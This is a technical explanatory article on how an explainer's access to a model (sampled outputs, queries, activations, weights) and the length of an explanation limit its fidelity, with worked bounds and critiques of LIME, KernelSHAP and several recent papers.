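# How an explainer's access to a model limits the accuracy of its explanations

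## What an explainer can learn about a model

In machine learning, an explainer is a procedure, or a second model, that describes how another model behaves or computes. Engineers want such descriptions because they choose how a neural network is trained but don't directly choose what it learns, and the trained network doesn't come with an explanation of how it works. An explainer may be a short program that ranks the words of a prompt by their influence on the answer, or a large language model that writes a paragraph about another network's internal state. Both kinds draw on what they can observe of the model and on information they already had. A reader usually can't tell which source a given sentence came from.

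Suppose a bank runs a language model that reads a loan application and answers "approve" or "refuse". It refuses one applicant, and the bank passes the case to a second program, which writes, "Two missed payments last year led to the refusal." The bank's model is the explained model, the second program is the explainer, and its sentence is the explanation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls the explained model the target model.

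The sentence's accuracy depends on the explanation target, which is the fact about the explained model that an explanation has to get right, in training or in scoring. Here the target might be whether the model would have approved the same application without the missed payments, or which line of the form affected the answer most. The sentence could be right on the first target and wrong on the second. Li and colleagues use targets of this kind: which inputs make an internal feature active, what the output becomes after an experimenter swaps one internal state for another, and whether an answer changes when a hint is removed from the question.

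### Levels of access

Access is what the explainer is allowed to observe about the model it explains. In the most limited form, sampled outputs, the explainer gets a file of past applications with the model's answer to each, and it cannot choose which applications are included. If missed payments and low income always occur together in the file, the explainer cannot tell which one affects the model's answers, however long the file is.

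Log-probabilities give an explainer more information per case than answers alone. A language model computes a probability for each possible answer before it emits one, and some interfaces return the logarithm of that probability. This lets an explainer distinguish a refusal with probability 0.51 (log-probability about −0.67) from one with probability 0.99 (about −0.01), which would look the same in a file of answers. An explainer without log-probabilities can estimate the probability by submitting the same case repeatedly and counting the refusals, but after a hundred repeats the standard error is still about five percentage points for a probability near one half.

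With chosen queries, the explainer writes its own applications. It can delete the missed payments, keep the income and resubmit the application to test a counterfactual, which is what the explained model would have done had the input been different. Some methods allow only masked queries, which are copies of the original input with parts hidden. The levels of access don't form a strict order because the freedom to choose queries and the amount of information returned per query can vary independently. For example, an interface might accept any query but return only yes or no.

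*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, calls all of this behavioural evidence. It consists of a finite set of input-output pairs, with the model treated as a black box.

Activations come from inside the run. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a part called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to a running vector, the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, the step at layer ℓ is

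h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h′(ℓ) is the stream after the attention part has added its share. An activation is the vector the network holds at a given layer and token position. A model with thirty layers that reads a 500-token application produces 15,000 residual-stream vectors for that one case, and an explainer with this level of access receives some or all of them.

Weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. An explainer that has them can run the model and so produce every other kind of observation on demand. It can also overwrite an activation midway through a run and see how the answer changes. Explainers of closed commercial models often have access to neither activations nor weights.

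### From model to explanation

Call the explained model M, the explainer's observations O and the explanation E. M is uncertain at the start, since many different models might sit behind the bank's interface. The three form a Markov chain, M → O → E, if the explanation depends on the model only through the observations:

P(E | M, O) = P(E | O).

Venkataramanan (2015), in *Data Processing, Fano’s Inequality, Channel Coding Converse*, a Cambridge engineering handout, gives an example that fits the explainer's position well: a signal, a noisy version of it, and an estimate that uses the noisy version alone. By the data-processing inequality, no processing of the observations can increase the information they carry about the model:

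I(M; E) ≤ I(M; O).

Here I(M; O) is the mutual information, H(M) − H(M | O), or the uncertainty about M in bits minus the average uncertainty that remains after seeing O. To prove the inequality, we can write the information that O and E jointly provide about M as either I(M; O) + I(M; E | O) or I(M; E) + I(M; O | E). The chain condition makes I(M; E | O) zero, and I(M; O | E) is never negative, so I(M; O) is at least as large as I(M; E).

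A longer explanation, or one from a larger explainer, therefore has the same limit. But the chain condition must be checked in each case. An explainer that began as a copy of the explained model, or that learned from that model's past answers, has another source of information about M, and O must include that source before the inequality applies.

A small case gives the ceiling a number. Suppose eight accounts of the loan model are possible, all equally likely, and the explainer receives one bit, the answer to a single query. Its best policy names one account after "approve" and another after "refuse". It can name only two accounts out of eight, so it is right with probability at most 2/8 = 1/4. With N equally likely accounts and b bits there are 2^b possible messages, and

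P(correct) ≤ 2^b / N.

An explainer choosing among eight equally likely accounts of a model has a 1/8 chance of being right if it observes nothing. Three yes-or-no queries can raise that chance to 1, provided the eight accounts predict eight different patterns of answers. A query on which all eight agree doesn't help the explainer choose between them, so the choice of queries matters a lot when each answer is short.

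In this bound, b is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different messages that can arrive. Replacing b with mutual information gives wrong results, because mutual information is an average. For example, with eight equally likely accounts, an observation might reveal the true one a third of the time and otherwise be blank. It carries one bit on average, yet the explainer is right with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/8) = 5/12, which is more than the 1/4 that the bound would allow if b were one. The bound still holds with the correct b, which is a little over three because nine different messages can arrive.

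### Prior knowledge and the input-only baseline

Treating the accounts as equally likely was a simplification. Anyone who knows lending would guess missed payments before looking at this bank's model. If that account has a prior probability of 0.8, an explainer with no access to the model that writes "missed payments" every time is right 80% of the time. Its explanations carry zero bits about the model, since they would be the same whatever the model. In general, the bound is 2^b × p, where p is the prior probability of the likeliest account. When p = 0.8, observing the model can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points.

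A high score doesn't by itself show that the explanation contains information from the explained model. Testing for this requires an input-only baseline, a predictor that receives the same text as the explained model but none of its internals, and predicts the same explanation target. If the baseline scores 80% and an explainer with activations scores 84%, only the four-point difference is evidence that the activations helped. Even then the baseline must be strong, because a predictor with fewer training examples or parameters than the explainer will score lower for reasons unrelated to access. The problem is probably worst for verbalizers, language models that turn another model's activations into text, because a verbalizer also draws on all the prior knowledge of a language model.

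Barez and colleagues include a similar subtraction in their measure of how useful an explanation is to people. They take the probability that a person correctly predicts the model's behaviour with the explanation and subtract the probability that the person does so without it.

### Usable information

The 2^b/N bound is restrictive when access is narrow, but it hardly matters for activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that Li and colleagues use in their experiments, one residual-stream vector has 4,096 entries. At 16 bits each, that makes 65,536 bits, enough to index far more accounts than anyone could write down. Weights provide even more information, since they determine the model's behaviour on every input. Yet an explainer that has the weights may still be able to report very little. A loan form with thirty yes-or-no fields allows 2^30 different applications, about a billion,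 and a claim such as "the model never refuses on grounds of age alone" covers all of them. The weights determine whether the claim is true, but working out the answer from them can be difficult.

Shannon's measure ignores that difficulty because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put a limited observer in its place. They start from a family V of predictors, the only ones this observer can use: all linear classifiers, say, or all networks up to some size. Each predictor f takes an input X and assigns a probability to every value of the quantity Y that the observer wants to know. The remaining uncertainty is the smallest average surprise that any member of V achieves:

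H_V(Y | X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log f(Y | X).

Writing H_V(Y | ∅) for the same quantity when the predictor gets no input, the usable information from X to Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

(Strictly, the minimum is an infimum.) Xu and colleagues require that the observer always be able to ignore X, so the result is never negative. If V contains every possible function, the definition reduces to mutual information.

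Their main example is a message encrypted with RSA, a public-key cipher. Unlimited computation can turn the ciphertext into plain text, so both have the same mutual information with, for instance, the message's topic. But a reader with ordinary language-processing tools can learn a good deal about the topic from the plain text and almost nothing from the ciphertext. Decryption therefore creates usable information, even though the data-processing inequality rules out a gain in mutual information.

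Something similar can happen inside a network. Suppose the loan model refuses whenever the country on the identity card differs from the country on the payslip, with two possible countries and all four combinations equally common. Together, the two fields determine the answer, so they carry one bit of information about it. A reader that can only take a weighted sum of the fields and convert it to a probability can do no better than assign a 50% chance of refusal to every case, so the fields give it zero usable bits. If a layer computes whether the countries differ and writes the result along one direction of the residual stream, the same reader can get the whole bit from that activation.

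For a fixed model, the activation is a function of the application text, so it can't contain more Shannon information about the answer than the text does. A baseline that reads only the text could therefore, in principle, match any explainer that reads activations, given enough computing power. Any advantage the explainer has is in usable information, because the network has already done some of the computing that the explainer would otherwise have to do. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines the corresponding quantity as the information in one variable about another that a predictor can use beyond what a third provides. When these variables are the activation, the explanation target and the input text, respectively, this quantity formalizes the comparison with an input-only baseline.

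One can estimate usable information from samples, which is hard to do for mutual information when the data have many dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the estimation error that typically shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, as long as V is not too rich. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that usable information can be negative on a single case. For example, if a reader gives the right answer probability 1/2 before seeing an activation and 1/4 afterwards, the usable information is −1 bit.

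The measure depends on the reader, so a strong reader makes the result harder to interpret. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from activations. Barez and colleagues warn that a highly nonlinear probe may itself be computing the property from features that merely correlate with it. They describe a check called the control task, in which the experimenter assigns random labels to the inputs and trains the same kind of probe to predict them. The probe's selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. Low selectivity means that the probe's flexibility could account for its success.

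### Fidelity

Fidelity is how well an explanation agrees with the model on the explanation target. The simplest measure is agreement with outputs, the share of inputs on which a prediction from the explanation matches the model's answer. Counterfactual prediction is the share of altered inputs or activations for which the explanation correctly predicts the model's new answer. Reconstruction measures how closely an activation rebuilt from the explanation matches the original, often as squared error divided by the variance of the activations, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always predicting the average activation. Matching to a reference label measures how similar the explanation is to a description from a person or another method, and a language model often judges the similarity.

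These scores can disagree about the same explanation. An explanation can score well by matching a reference label that is wrong. If income and missed payments always went together in the test set, an explanation that gave "low income" as the bank's reason, when the real reason was missed payments, would get a perfect score for agreement with outputs on ordinary applications. A single counterfactual query could expose the error.

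An explainer cannot rule out some errors by querying the model. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical input–output behaviour may implement very different computations. Suppose one loan model compares the two countries and another has memorised the four combinations, and both give the same answers with the same probabilities on every application. If the explanation target is the answer, an explanation of either model also works for the other. If the target is the computation, and the two models are equally likely beforehand, an explainer with only queries has N = 2 and b = 0. Even after a million queries, its best guess is right with probability 1/2, and it needs activations or weights to do better.

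## How much error a short explanation must make

An explainer that has a model's weights can compute the model's answer to any input, but its explanation still has to be short enough to read. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, estimate that a person reading English around the clock would take in about 4 billion bits a year. A small language model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 billion bits even at 4 bits per parameter, so its weights, which are a complete explanation of its behaviour, would take about seven years to read. A shorter explanation may have to be wrong on some inputs, and a counting argument gives a first estimate of how many.

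### Counting the explanations

Suppose the bank's form has ten yes-or-no fields. There are then 2^10 = 1,024 possible applications, so a loan model is a table of 1,024 yes-or-no answers, and there are 2^1024 possible tables. An explanation in any language predicts one of these tables. Its error rate e is the share of the 1,024 applications on which its prediction differs from the model's answer.

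For e up to one half, a predicted table lies within error rate e of at most 2^(1024·H(e)) models, where H is the binary entropy:

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

Since H(0.1) is about 0.469, one explanation can serve at most about 2^480 models at 10% error. Covering all 2^1024 models therefore takes at least 2^544 explanations, and telling that many apart takes about 544 bits. Other error rates give other minimum lengths:

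| Tolerated error rate | Minimum length in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 |
| 1% | 941 |
| 10% | 544 |
| 25% | 193 |
| 40% | 30 |

This tradeoff between length and error is the subject of rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* that a well-chosen set of explanations can come close to the counting bound. The set is larger than the bound by a factor that grows only polynomially with the size of the table, which adds few bits to each explanation when the table is large.

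At seven bits per character, 544 bits is 78 characters, or about one sentence. But the minimum length doubles with each field added to the form. With thirty fields, an explanation with 10% error needs at least 570 million bits, which would take seven weeks to read without a break at Suzuki and Wang's rate. With forty fields, reading it would take about 145 years.

Covering every possible model is a severe requirement, and excluding the few hardest models barely loosens it, because nearly all the others are about as hard to explain. On the ten-field form, explanations of up to 500 bits can describe at most about one model in seven trillion at 10% error.

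### The complexity gap

The counting argument covers all models at once, whereas Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses Kolmogorov complexity to look for a limit on each model separately. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f on some fixed universal computer. A model that refuses whenever there are missed payments has a very short program, however many fields the form has. A table of coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the table itself.

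In Rao's framework, an explanation is a function g that predicts the outputs of f, and it counts as interpretable if K(g) is at most some budget k. By the complexity-gap theorem, g must differ from any computable f on at least one input if K(g) is less than K(f) − c, where the constant c depends only on the computer. This is because if g agreed with f everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(g) would be at least K(f).

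A single error among a billion applications may not matter much. Rao's next theorem gives a lower bound on the size of the worst error, which is the smallest distance between one of the model's outputs and any other possible output. This adds nothing when the outputs are "approve" and "refuse", since the model and its explanation already disagree somewhere. If the output is a real-valued credit score, other scores lie arbitrarily close to it, so the bound is zero.

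Neither theorem sets a lower bound on the average error. For example, suppose a model reads applications with thirty yes-or-no fields and refuses applicants who have missed payments, except when seven particular fields all read "yes". For those 2^23 applications, its answers were fixed by coin toss. The model's complexity is about 8.4 million bits, yet the one-line rule about missed payments is wrong on only about 0.4% of applications.

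Rao gives an average-error theorem for random yes/no functions of n binary inputs. With probability at least 1 − 2^(−n), every explanation of up to about 2^n − n bits is supposed to be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is too strong, because an explanation could list the answers to 70% of the inputs and predict "refuse" for the rest. It would need about 0.7 × 2^n bits and be wrong on about 15% of the inputs. The gap is in the proof's last step. Any one explanation has a chance of at most e^(−2^n/8) of being right on more than three-quarters of the inputs, and Rao multiplies this by the number of explanations. The product is small only if explanations are limited to less than about 0.18 × 2^n bits. The theorem holds up to that limit, which is close to the 193 bits out of 1,024 that counting gives for 25% error.

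### Smooth models

Many models return a number that changes gradually with the input. A function f of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, is L-Lipschitz if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y, so L is a speed limit on the output. Writing κ(δ) for the shortest length that achieves worst-case error δ, Rao shows that, for a fixed number of inputs,

κ(δ) = O((L/δ)^d log(L/δ)).

The construction cuts the input cube into m^d cells and stores the model's value at the centre of each. Every point is within √d/(2m) of its cell's centre, so the error is at most L√d/(2m), and setting m to L√d/(2δ), rounded up, keeps the error within δ. For L = 1 and δ = 0.1, the construction needs 8^2 = 64 cells for a model with two inputs and 16^10, about a trillion, for a model with ten.

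This shows that a certain length is enough, but a much shorter explanation might also work. Rao adds a lower bound, an error of at least the order of L·2^(−k/d) for an explanation of k bits, and concludes that exponential growth with dimension is unavoidable. But solving this bound for k gives roughly d·log₂(L/δ), which grows only linearly with d and is about 33 bits in the ten-input case. The lower bound also fails for some Lipschitz functions, such as a constant function, which satisfies the definition for every L and can be explained exactly in a few bits.

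A counting argument supports Rao's conclusion for the hardest functions. We can divide the ten-dimensional cube into 4^10 cells of side 1/4 and put a cone of slope 1 and height 1/8 in each, pointing either up or down. Any two of the resulting functions differ by 1/4 at the centre of some cell, so no explanation can be within 0.1 of both. Telling them all apart takes 4^10 bits, a little over a million. For some smooth functions, the length of the explanation must therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, though a particular credit-scoring model may not be one of them.

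Real inputs also rarely fill the whole cube. Rao shows that for a Lipschitz model the exponent d can drop to the dimension of the set that contains the inputs. If data with 1,000 coordinates lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, the exponent is about 10.

### Trained networks are not typical functions

Loan models are produced by training rather than chosen at random. If a training run is repeatable, its code, data and random seed together form a program that reproduces the network, so K(f) is at most their combined length, however many weights the network has. If a short program also generated the data, K(f) is small.

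For an individual model, the tradeoff between length and error can be very different from the one in the counting table. Vereshchagin and Vitányi treat the whole table of answers as one string and ask for the shortest program that produces a string within a given error of it. Averaged over random tables, this matches the counting result, but a single table can have almost any curve of error against length. In one of their examples, scaled to a table with a million answers, about 82,000 bits achieve an error of one in six, where a typical table would need 350,000. With somewhat fewer bits, the error stays near one in three. Rao expects diminishing returns from longer explanations, based on a theorem about explanations beyond some sufficiently large length. The error is already zero beyond K(f) bits, so that theorem doesn't rule out a sudden improvement at a length someone might actually read.

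Vereshchagin and Vitányi also describe an experiment on a noisy picture of a cross, which used an ordinary compression algorithm in place of the ideal shortest program. Reproducing the picture exactly took about 3,100 bits. The best description at about 250 bits was the clean cross with three wrong pixels. A model that follows a simple rule with many arbitrary exceptions would probably have a similar curve, and an explanation that gave only the rule would be short and mostly right.

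It is hard to find out which kind of curve a given network has, because no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity and approximations can approach it only from above. An engineer can show that a short, accurate explanation exists by finding one, but failing to find one shows very little. Even if one exists, an explainer that can only query the network may be unable to find it. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) addresses this problem.

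K(f) also depends on the choice of universal computer. Changing the computer can change K(f) by up to a fixed number of bits, which could easily exceed the 1,024 bits of the ten-field table. For example, in a language with the bank's model built in as a command, one word explains the model completely. The counting bound avoids this problem as long as the language is fixed before the model is chosen, because k bits can distinguish at most 2^k tables in any language.

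A low K(f) doesn't make a model understandable, either. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a training script may count as a short description of a network even though someone reading it would learn almost nothing about which applications the network refuses. Suzuki and Wang treat shortness only as necessary for interpretability, which is safer than defining interpretability as shortness, as Rao does.

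### Local explanations

A global explanation covers every input, and a local one covers only inputs near a chosen case x₀. Rao states that for an L-Lipschitz model, a local explanation that is accurate to δ within distance r of x₀ needs only O(log(Lr/δ)) bits, which would remove the exponential dependence on dimension. The proof works when r is at most δ/L. For larger r, it divides the neighbourhood into about (Lr/δ)^d pieces with a separate value for each, but doesn't count the bits needed to store those values. When r is at most δ/L, the model's output stays within δ of its value at x₀, so that value can serve as the explanation. For example, an applicant might be told "Your score is 0.62, and very similar applications score about the same," which is accurate but of little use to them.

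Local explanations are short because they cover few cases. If seven of the applicant's answers on the ten-field form stay fixed and the other three vary, there are eight possible applications. Recording the model's answer to each takes eight bits, and specifying which three fields vary takes seven more, so fifteen bits give an exact explanation even if the full table is random.

A narrower explanation target requires even less information. "Would the model have approved this application without the missed payments?" has a one-bit answer. So does the question in Li and colleagues' experiments, which is whether removing a hint changes a model's answer. If a target has A possible values, log₂ A bits, rounded up, are enough to state the right one, however complex the model is.

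Restricting the explanation to one input doesn't help as much if the target is the full distribution over long outputs. Let Q(y | x) be the probability that a model answers input x with y, and let a complete explanation at x be a text from which a fixed program can compute all these probabilities to any precision. Suzuki and Wang prove that, up to a constant and a logarithmic term,

length of explanation + log₂(1/Q(y | x)) ≥ C(y | x),

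where C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y. The reason is that the explanation, together with a code of about log₂(1/Q(y | x)) bits for picking y out of the distribution, is enough to reconstruct y. If a model reliably recites a particular 1,000-digit random number when prompted, a complete explanation of its behaviour on that prompt needs about 3,300 bits, because it has to contain the number.

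The inequality, averaged over a task's inputs and correct outputs, links explanation length to performance. A model that assigns high probability to correct outputs that no short program could produce can't have a short, complete explanation. The inequality gives no useful bound for yes-or-no answers, because C(y | x) is then at most a constant. It also doesn't restrict a model that predicts coin tosses as well as anyone can, because log₂(1/Q(y | x)) is then about as large as C(y | x). Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that these two terms can be close, but show that they aren't in general. Their proof covers only completely faithful explanations, and they recommend explaining just the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

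### What a regulator can require

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible explanation error. A regulator would have to restrict models to those simple enough to explain, accept some error, or give up on explanations that people can follow. Rao treats unrestricted capability as unlimited K(f) and applies the worst-case theorem, reasoning that the error becomes non-negligible as the model's complexity grows beyond what people can read. But the theorem's bound doesn't increase with the gap in complexity, and the thirty-field model with its millions of random exceptions has a one-line explanation that is right 99.6% of the time. It follows only that if a model's complexity exceeds what people can read, no readable explanation matches it on every input.

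Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU AI Act may be contradictory in this way, because it requires a system to be transparent enough for users to "interpret the system's output" while remaining accurate. The theorems don't show that these two requirements conflict, because interpreting an output requires much less than reproducing the model on every input.

Rao's proposal for purpose-specific requirements holds up better. Each requirement would specify the inputs that matter for a purpose, the tolerable error, the acceptable form of explanation and its maximum length. For a refused applicant, the inputs could be the same application with and without the missed payments, and the tolerable error could be zero. An auditor might ask whether the model ever refuses someone because of age alone. The answer is one bit long, but if age is one of thirty yes-or-no fields, checking every case could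 take 2^29 comparisons, more than 500 million.

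## Explaining a model from masked queries

Suppose a refused applicant's form has thirty entries, and the bank wants to know which two or three mattered most. An explainer that can only query the model can hide some entries, resubmit the form and record how the probability of refusal changes. LIME and KernelSHAP, two widely used explainers, do this many times, choosing at random which entries to hide. They then fit the results with a simple formula in which each entry adds a fixed amount to the output.

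### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It starts by cutting the input into d parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the super-pixels of an image, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. A mask z is a list of d zeros and ones, where 1 keeps a part and 0 hides it. LIME draws the number of parts to keep at random, then draws the parts themselves, deletes or greys out the rest, and queries the model. It gives each answer a weight of exp(−D²/s²), where D is the distance between the masked input and the original and s is a chosen width, so masks that hide little count for more. Finally, it fits a linear surrogate,

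g(z) = w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d,

by minimising the weighted squared difference between g(z) and the model's answers. Only K of the w's may differ from zero, so that the explanation stays short. LIME chooses the K parts with Lasso, a regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero, and then refits those K weights by least squares.

In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Explanations of this kind can't capture every behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", for example, the presence or absence of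 particular patches won't account for the label. The fit is also uncertain because the masks are random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking this uncertainty.

KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), fits the same kind of surrogate but chooses the weighting so that the result approximates Shapley values. In game theory, a player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds to a team's score, over all the orders in which the players could join. Here the players are the parts of the input and the score is the model's output. Suppose the probability of refusal is 0.1 with both missed payments and low income hidden, 0.5 with only missed payments shown, 0.3 with only low income shown, and 0.9 with both shown. Missed payments add 0.4 if they come first and 0.6 if they come second, so their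 Shapley value is 0.5. Low income adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.3.

For an input with M parts, Lundberg and Lee prove that the regression recovers these values if a mask that keeps m parts has weight

π(m) = (M − 1) / [C(M, m) · m · (M − m)],

where C(M, m) is the number of ways to choose m parts from M. With ten parts, a mask that keeps one or nine of them has 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five. The weight is infinite for m = 0 and m = M, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly when all the parts are hidden and when none are. In the example, the surrogate is 0.1 + 0.5z₁ + 0.3z₂. It is right at both ends but predicts 0.6 for missed payments alone, where the model returns 0.5.

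An exact calculation needs all 2^M masks, over a billion for a form with thirty entries, so KernelSHAP samples them. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compares KernelSHAP's regression with the older approach of averaging over randomly sampled feature orders. The regression was much more accurate for the same number of queries, on a dense decision tree over ten features and on a sparse one that used three of a hundred features.

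### Queries as a communication channel

To study when masked queries can find a short, accurate explanation, Karakaya and Ercetin treat the explanation as a message and each query as one use of a noisy channel. In their main model, the answer to a query with mask z is

Y = z₁Φ₁ + … + z_dΦ_d + ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and only k of the d weights in Φ differ from zero. The set of those k parts is the support, and the explainer has to identify it exactly. If all supports are equally likely, the support entropy is

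H = log₂ C(d, k).

An explainer with T queries has to learn R = H/T bits per query, which Karakaya and Ercetin call the explanation rate. They define the capacity per query as the largest mutual information between the weights and one answer that any random choice of masks can achieve:

C = sup I(Φ; Y | Z).

The first theorem is a strong converse. If the rate R is greater than the capacity C, the probability of a wrong answer is at least 1 − e^(−AT) for some positive constant A, so it approaches one as the problem grows, whatever method the explainer uses. The achievability theorem states that if R is less than C and the masks are random, for example chosen by independent coin tosses, the error of a maximum-likelihood decoder approaches zero. Together, the theorems would make C the exact limit on the rate at which masked queries can explain a model.

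The number of queries needed depends strongly on what the explanation has to contain. Let C_max be the most information that a single mask can provide. To find a sparse support, the explainer needs more than about

(k / C_max) · log₂(d/k)

queries. A dense explanation has to give all d weights, each between −B and B, to a precision of δ, and this takes more than about

(d / C_max) · log₂(B/δ)

queries. With a thousand parts, five of which matter, and a precision of one hundredth of B, the dense explanation needs about 170 times as many queries for the same C_max. Karakaya and Ercetin use this difference to explain why LIME, which looks for a few parts, can succeed with too few queries for KernelSHAP's dense regression.

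A small experiment tests the theory with d = 12, k = 2 and σ = 0.1. The two non-zero weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution. There are 66 possible supports, so H is log₂ 66, or 6.04 bits. The maximum-likelihood decoder fits each of the 66 pairs to the answers by least squares and selects the pair with the smallest error. A second decoder, standing in for LIME, runs Lasso on all twelve parts and keeps the two largest weights. A third, standing in for KernelSHAP, does the same with ordinary least squares.

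As a benchmark, Karakaya and Ercetin estimate how many queries it takes before the answers carry 6.04 bits about the weights. They report that the maximum-likelihood decoder changes sharply from failure to success near that many queries. Lasso needs more queries, and least squares needs the most because it has to determine twelve weights. But the maximum-likelihood decoder is practical here only because the case is so small, since choosing five parts out of a thousand would take about eight trillion separate fits.

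### Information about the wrong thing

The capacity C measures information about the whole weight vector, whereas the explainer only has to find the support. A mask that keeps all twelve parts shows how large the difference can be. Its answer is the sum of the two non-zero weights plus noise. The sum has variance 2 and the noise has variance 0.01, so the answer carries

½ log₂(1 + 2/0.01) = ½ log₂ 201 ≈ 3.8 bits

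about the weights. It carries no information about which parts matter, because the sum has the same distribution for all 66 supports. Yet no other mask provides more information by this measure. Hiding parts reduces the variance of the answer, and for a given variance a Gaussian answer has the highest entropy. The capacity is therefore 3.8 bits, and an explainer approaches it by almost never hiding anything.

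Two queries can't reliably identify the support, even though at 3.8 bits per query they could provide the 6.04 bits needed. Each part has a pattern of being kept or hidden across the queries, and an explainer can't tell apart two parts with the same pattern. Two queries allow only four patterns for the twelve parts, and three allow only eight, so the explainer needs at least four queries to be able to identify every support.

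The same argument gives a counterexample to the achievability theorem. With k = 2 and σ = 0.1 as before, 20 queries and 1.5 billion parts give a support entropy of 60 bits and a rate of 3 bits per query, which is below the capacity of 3.8. But 20 masks allow only about a million patterns, so on average about 1,400 parts share each pattern, and no decoder can tell which of them matters. Adding queries doesn't help if the number of parts grows to keep the rate at 3, because the number of parts per pattern then grows too. The proof bounds the chance of confusing the true support with each alternative, then asserts that the sum of these chances vanishes whenever R is below C, without deriving C from the individual bounds.

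The result is weaker for a fixed number of parts. With twelve, the rate 6.04/T falls towards zero as T grows, and the maximum-likelihood decoder does eventually succeed. It may take a long time, though, because about 8% of weights drawn from a standard normal distribution lie within 0.1 of zero, and a part with such a small weight is hard to distinguish from one with no effect.

Overstating the capacity makes the strong converse, which is an impossibility result, less restrictive but not false. Its proof also mistakenly drops a non-negative term from one side of an equation and treats what remains as an upper bound. That term is zero as long as the explainer chooses masks without already knowing the answer, which is true of any real explainer.

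### Noise and nonlinearity

The limit also depends on the noise. As σ approaches zero, ½ log₂(1 + 2/σ²) grows without bound, and so does the capacity. Many trained networks always return the same output for the same input, apart from small numerical differences. The theorem as stated therefore sets no limit on masked queries to these networks.

A real model isn't linear in the mask, so Karakaya and Ercetin treat the difference between the model and its linear surrogate as additional Gaussian noise. They note that this gives a lower bound on capacity, because Gaussian noise is the most harmful kind for a given variance. A lower bound can show that an explainer will succeed, but showing that every explainer must fail requires an upper bound, because the true capacity might be above the rate even when the lower bound is below it.

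In one experiment, Karakaya and Ercetin add a quadratic term, αzᵀQz, to a noiseless linear model, with a fixed matrix Q that describes how pairs of parts interact. When α is large, both ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) and Lasso fail to find the support, however strong the linear signal is. Karakaya and Ercetin attribute this to a shortage of information in the answers, but the failure comes from fitting a linear surrogate to a nonlinear model. Q doesn't depend on the weights, so an explainer with access to Q could subtract the quadratic term and recover the noiseless linear case. An explainer without access to Q would have to estimate the interactions as well, which takes more queries.

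Even when a model's answers are noiseless, an explainer needs a minimum number of queries. Telling d parts apart takes at least log₂ d masks. In the twelve-part case, five masks are enough for almost all weights if each part has a different pattern and appears in at least three of the five. If the model returns only "approve" or "refuse", each answer carries at most one bit, so distinguishing 66 possible supports takes at least seven queries. For a dense explanation, specifying thirty weights, each a whole number from 0 to 15, takes 120 bits. A noiseless answer is a sum between 0 and 450 and so carries at most 8.8 bits. The explainer therefore needs at least 14 queries, and 30 always suffice because it can show one part at a time.

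### How finely to divide an image

An explainer can also reduce the number of parts by making them larger. Karakaya and Ercetin test this on a standard photograph of an astronaut. They query a function in place of a trained network. The function sums the brightness of the visible pixels within a rectangle around the face and adds Gaussian noise, so they know the correct explanation in advance.

With 800 queries, the heatmap highlighted the face when the image was divided into about 60 super-pixels, but not when each of its about 10,000 pixels was treated as a separate part. A second experiment fixed the budget at T = 300 queries and varied the number of super-pixels, d. The correlation between the recovered and correct explanations stayed high while d was well below T/2, dropped quickly around that point, and fell towards zero as d passed T.

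Karakaya and Ercetin conclude that no decoder can produce explanations beyond some resolution, because support entropy grows with the number of parts, d, while the information from 300 queries stays about the same. But support entropy can't exceed d bits, since d parts have only 2^d subsets. When d equals the number of queries, T, the rate is at most one bit per query, and a numerical answer with moderate noise can carry more than one bit. The regression method explains more directly where the decline occurs. The experiment is described as using ridge regression, although a figure caption mentions Lasso. Ridge regression doesn't look for a sparse solution, so it needs about as many answers as there are unknown weights, and when the two numbers are close, a little noise can cause large errors.

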